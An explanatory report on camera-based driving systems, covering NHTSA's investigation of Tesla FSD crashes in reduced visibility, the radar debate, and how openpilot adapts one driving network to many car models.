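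Some of Wayve's newer vehicles use other sensors in addition to cameras. Driving Vision News (2026) describes a test ride in a Ford Mustang Mach-E that also had radar. Waabi, another self-driving company, says its single driving model can be transferred to vehicles with different sensors, controls and physical characteristics.

A controlled trial could separate the effects of load and camera position by driving the same van empty and fully loaded with the cameras in the same place, then moving the cameras while keeping the load constant. The CARLA results of Oh and Park suggest that the vehicle alone can matter a great deal, but their network had lidar and a fixed controller.

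### At the limit of grip

The racing policy in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* drove a real scaled car at the limit of its tyres' grip and beat both model predictive control and an expert human driver. Moderately randomizing the simulated car helped the policy transfer to the real one. The trial tested how the policy handled the car's dynamics without also requiring it to interpret camera images.

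*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) studies fast driving from images with opponents that can be hidden from view, but in the video game Gran Turismo 7 rather than on a real car. Its policy uses memory to keep track of cars that go out of view and is trained with a privileged critic. A real car would add camera faults, uncertain delays and tyres that differ from those in the game.

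Aghdasian and colleagues also tested their snow policy in simulation, on 50 random CARLA routes with a friction coefficient of 0.5. That is two and a half times the grip of the icy road (μ = 0.2) in the earlier examples.

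## Evidence from systems on public roads

Commercial camera-based systems drive much further than research cars, but nobody controls the light, road surface or choice of car on public roads as they would in an experiment. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone and has crashed in glare, fog and dust. comma.ai's openpilot uses one camera network to drive many models of car. Both systems require a driver to supervise them, so their road records reflect the driver's behaviour as well as the network's.

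### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By the time it published its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the count had risen to nine. NHTSA learned of two of the crashes from Tesla and the other seven from mandatory crash reports or the press. One person died and another was injured.

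NHTSA closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026 and upgraded it the same day to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Its opening document of the same title (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002. The new figure includes the 2025 and 2026 model years, so the increase doesn't mean the problem has spread. NHTSA also plans to analyse six recent incidents that may be related. Electrek (2026), a trade news site, gives the same totals in its July report and describes an engineering analysis as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

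The alleged defect is in the software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver, not in the cameras' inability to see through fog. Tesla added this software when it began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The software does the same job as the monitors in the handover experiments, with the driver as the backup controller.

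A human backup needs enough warning to react and stop the car. If the car is travelling at 25 m/s towards a stationary vehicle and the driver takes 2 seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking, the car needs about 90 metres to stop on a dry road (μ = 0.8). The warning therefore has to come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle. If it came one second before, the car would hit the vehicle before the driver started braking.

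Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A network with memory might still account for a vehicle after losing sight of it in dust, but only driving more slowly would help with a vehicle it never detected.

On 2 July 2026, the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked how long FSD takes to detect a visibility problem, alert the driver and disengage. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

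NHTSA also asks Tesla about changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility. A monitor tuned to give fewer false alarms usually misses more real problems, so NHTSA asks for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and for any trade-offs Tesla observed.

The request that drew the most attention was for emails, test records and technical reports related to "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it does not show what the tests found or whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

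Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, extended the deadline for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the individual crashes, to 23 September. The investigation was still open at that point, but its status in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

### The dispute over cameras alone

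Tesla announced in May 2021 that it would remove the forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y, according to 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek's. According to this second-hand account, Tesla engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, but chief executive Elon Musk overruled them. He reportedly conceded later, in a private message, that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available.

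Radar measures distance and relative speed with radio waves, which pass through fog and dust much better than light does and are unaffected by glare, so it could detect a vehicle ahead that the cameras had lost. The usual objection is that radar also produces misleading echoes, for example from bridges and road signs, so the car may brake unnecessarily when the sensors disagree. Both arguments are plausible. In simulations by Tao and colleagues, a second sensor helped with damaged camera images only if the network had learned to combine the two.

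Tesla's public statements, as quoted by the agency, mostly defend camera-only driving by citing the system's capabilities. In one post, Tesla wrote that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and concluded that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. That would be about 200 million miles a day, including miles driven without FSD. Data on this scale should help the network recognise unusual objects and unfamiliar light, but it cannot supply the position of a vehicle that the cameras do not show.

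Musk and Tesla have also made claims about visibility. Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions" in response to a post that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" in reply to a video of such a drive. A successful drive shows that the system can sometimes cope, but is little evidence of how often it fails. Even 100 successful drives in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of about 3 per cent.

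Tesla's main technical answer to glare is "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that this eliminates the degradation glare causes in its camera system. The name suggests that the network uses the camera sensor's light measurements before ordinary image processing alters them. If so, it could use details that the processing would have discarded. It still could not recover details where the sun had saturated the sensor, or detect a vehicle when dust blocked the light from it. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the test results and an assessment of whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

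Tesla also updated the software that detects poor visibility. It began work on the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though "affected" could mean only an earlier warning. If the nine were a random sample of such crashes, the true share that the update might have affected could be anywhere from about 7 to 70 per cent.

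Comparing the same car models with and without radar would be more useful than either side's general arguments. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's internal tests in poor visibility from before and after Tesla dropped radar in 2021. Tests on the same roads with the same software would be best, since Tesla has changed much else in FSD since then.

### Nine crashes over an unknown distance

Calculating a crash rate for FSD in fog or glare requires knowing how far it has driven in those conditions. Nine crashes would be one every 1.1 million kilometres if that distance were 10 million kilometres, but one every 111 million if it were a billion. The number of vehicles under investigation can't be used to estimate the distance, because it includes every Tesla in the United States that has ever had FSD activated, even if its owner used the system only once.

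NHTSA has asked for Tesla's monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather or light, so even a complete answer would not show how far the cars drove in poor visibility. A fair comparison with human drivers would also need their crash rate in the same conditions, because people also crash more often in fog.

The investigation's definition of poor visibility also excludes conditions that the vehicle can overcome, including ordinary rain that wipers can clear and darkness that headlights can illuminate. The nine crashes therefore provide little evidence about FSD at night.

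The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. According to a 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Markey, a crash can also destroy the equipment that would have reported it, so the most serious crashes may be missing from Tesla's data. Outsiders cannot check all of the evidence either. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidential treatment for one entire response, and no public version exists.

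Supervision also hides failures. If drivers prevented 99 out of every 100 collisions that FSD would otherwise have caused in poor visibility, nine crashes would correspond to 900 dangerous failures. If less attentive drivers prevented only 90 out of 100, the same 900 failures would lead to 90 crashes. A change in the crash count could therefore come from the software or from the people supervising it.

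NHTSA includes a crash if FSD was engaged at any time from 15 seconds before the crash began, even if FSD was not in control at impact. The count therefore includes crashes that follow a last-second handover, but also those in which the driver took over and then made a mistake. The logs and videos that NHTSA has requested could help distinguish these two kinds of crash.

Drivers' expectations may also have contributed. The agency suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes did not know that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. Topka (2025), who directs the agency's Office of Defects Investigation, had already written to Tesla about features and public statements that might encourage people to rely on FSD too much, even though the owner's manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive. A crash in glare can involve an obscured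 camera, a late alert and a driver who expected the car to handle the conditions, and the total of nine does not show how much each contributed.

### One driving network for many cars

openpilot addresses differences between vehicles by keeping most of them out of the driving network. The network outputs a desired curvature and acceleration, and a separate layer converts these into commands for the particular car. The same camera network can therefore drive a Toyota and a Hyundai without receiving their specifications, which MVAdapt's network needs.

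The conversion depends on how the car accepts steering commands. Some cars accept a steering-wheel angle. To follow a bend with a radius of 50 metres at low speed, a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres must turn its front wheels by 3.2 degrees. With an assumed steering ratio of 15, or 15 degrees at the steering wheel for each degree at the road wheels, the command is 48 degrees. If the true ratio is 16.5, the same command produces a radius of 55 metres.

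Other cars accept a steering torque, so openpilot needs an estimate of how much sideways acceleration that torque produces. At 25 m/s, a bend with a radius of 500 metres requires 1.25 m/s² of sideways acceleration. If the estimate for full torque is 2.5 m/s², the controller starts with half torque. If full torque actually produces only 2.0 m/s², half torque produces 1.0 m/s², and the car follows a radius of 625 metres until feedback corrects the error.

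Because the network still has to tolerate some error in this conversion, Goff and colleagues trained it with random steering delays and wind. The simulator produced each new image from the position the disturbed car had reached, so the network could learn what the road looks like after a late or weak response and how to recover.

comma.ai's release notes for *openpilot 0.11* (2026) list the disturbances for the newer network. For steering, they are delay, errors in compensating for the delay, and changes to the sideways acceleration and steering. For speed, they are delay, errors in compensating for it, road slope, and changes to the accelerator and brake response. Including errors in the compensation means that the network doesn't learn to rely on a perfect delay estimate. An earlier release, *openpilot 0.10.3*, made the disturbances start from zero in each simulated drive, which training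 in the learned simulator required.

The older simulator shifted and redrew recorded images. Goff and colleagues explain in their companion post that this worked only for shifts of less than about 4 metres and assumed that other road users would not react. It also left visual errors that the network could learn to exploit. According to *openpilot 0.11*, the small range made it hard to teach the network to reach a sensible speed, and the learned simulator improved this.

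The learned simulator also supplies the correct action for each simulated situation. To make it steer back after a deviation, comma.ai gives it information about where the recorded car will be a few seconds later. This makes it a privileged expert. For example, if the human driver in the recording braked for a pedestrian who stepped out, the simulator could label braking as correct before the pedestrian was visible.

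### Learning each car's steering on the road

The values stored for a car model can be wrong for a particular car, and some change with wear or road conditions. openpilot therefore uses a Kalman filter with a bicycle model to estimate properties such as the steering ratio, tyre stiffness and any constant steering offset. A 2024 version of *Source code for selfdrive.locationd.paramsd* limits the estimated steering ratio to between half and twice the stored value, and discards saved estimates if the device is now in a different car. The limits keep a bad estimate of the ratio from causing very large steering errors, but an estimate that is wrong by 30 per cent could still pass.

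A second program learns how much sideways acceleration a given steering torque produces. It uses only data from speeds above 15 m/s and requires at least 4,000 data points. These requirements make the estimate more reliable, but a car driven only in town may never meet them. The program is also too slow to detect a sudden change, such as the start of an icy bend.

In 2025, comma.ai's *openpilot 0.9.9* introduced a separate estimator for delay. It measures how long the car takes to reach the sideways acceleration that openpilot requests, including computing time and the response times of the steering motor and the car itself. This delay varies between car models and even between cars of the same model.

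Suppose openpilot underestimates the delay by 0.2 seconds as the car enters a bend with a radius of 600 metres at 30 m/s. Two seconds after it should have started to turn, the car is nearly 0.6 metres outside its path, unless new images have led to a correction. The same error has no visible effect on a straight road, so the estimator needs bends or small steering movements to learn the delay.

In that first version, openpilot recorded the estimator's values but did not use them for driving, so comma.ai could check them on users' cars without risk. The next release, *openpilot 0.10*, began to use the values, which the company reported had settled reliably for different cars. It expected this to make steering more accurate on some cars. The report is good evidence that a system can estimate delay during ordinary driving, but not that using the estimates improves steering.

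None of these estimates gives the friction coefficient μ, which is hard to estimate from gentle driving. openpilot also limits sideways acceleration, and *openpilot 0.9.9* made this limit consistent across all speeds for Tesla cars. A limit that is safe on dry asphalt may allow more sideways acceleration than the tires can sustain on ice.

### What openpilot's road use has tested

Before the road deployment, Goff and colleagues ran their lane-keeping trials in MetaDrive, a different simulator from the one used to train the policies. The simulator-trained policy succeeded in all 24 trials, which shows that it could recover in unfamiliar images. The trials did not compare how well it drives different real cars.

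In the road deployment, 500 people used the policy, which is much broader use than a trial with one test car. The deployment shows that a camera network can steer ordinary cars with the help of car-specific control, although only the steering was end-to-end. Because the drivers could take over at any time, it is not evidence of safe driving without supervision.

openpilot also has a mode called Experimental, in which the network controls the speed as well. This was not new: as Goff and colleagues recount in their companion post, comma.ai had already released a network trained end to end to plan speed in openpilot 0.9.0. According to *openpilot 0.11*, users of its development version now choose Experimental mode more often than openpilot's conventional cruise control. But people who install a development version may be unusually willing to try new features, and they can switch modes when the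 weather or traffic gets difficult. Their preference suggests that the driving has become more comfortable or useful, without showing how often the network makes a dangerous mistake.

Even with a shared driving network, the control still has to be tuned for each car. *openpilot 0.10* includes fixes for steering wheels that oscillated on the highway in certain Hyundai models and for a Ford Bronco Sport that steered too far at high speed. Both problems would be expected if the delay or steering response differed from the controller's assumptions, but the release notes do not give the causes.

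To measure how much the live estimates help, comma.ai could switch them on and off at random in the same cars and compare how closely each car follows the requested curvature. This would be easier to measure than crashes, since every bend provides data. Drivers' interventions would be a less reliable measure, because people take over for reasons unrelated to steering, such as preferring another lane.
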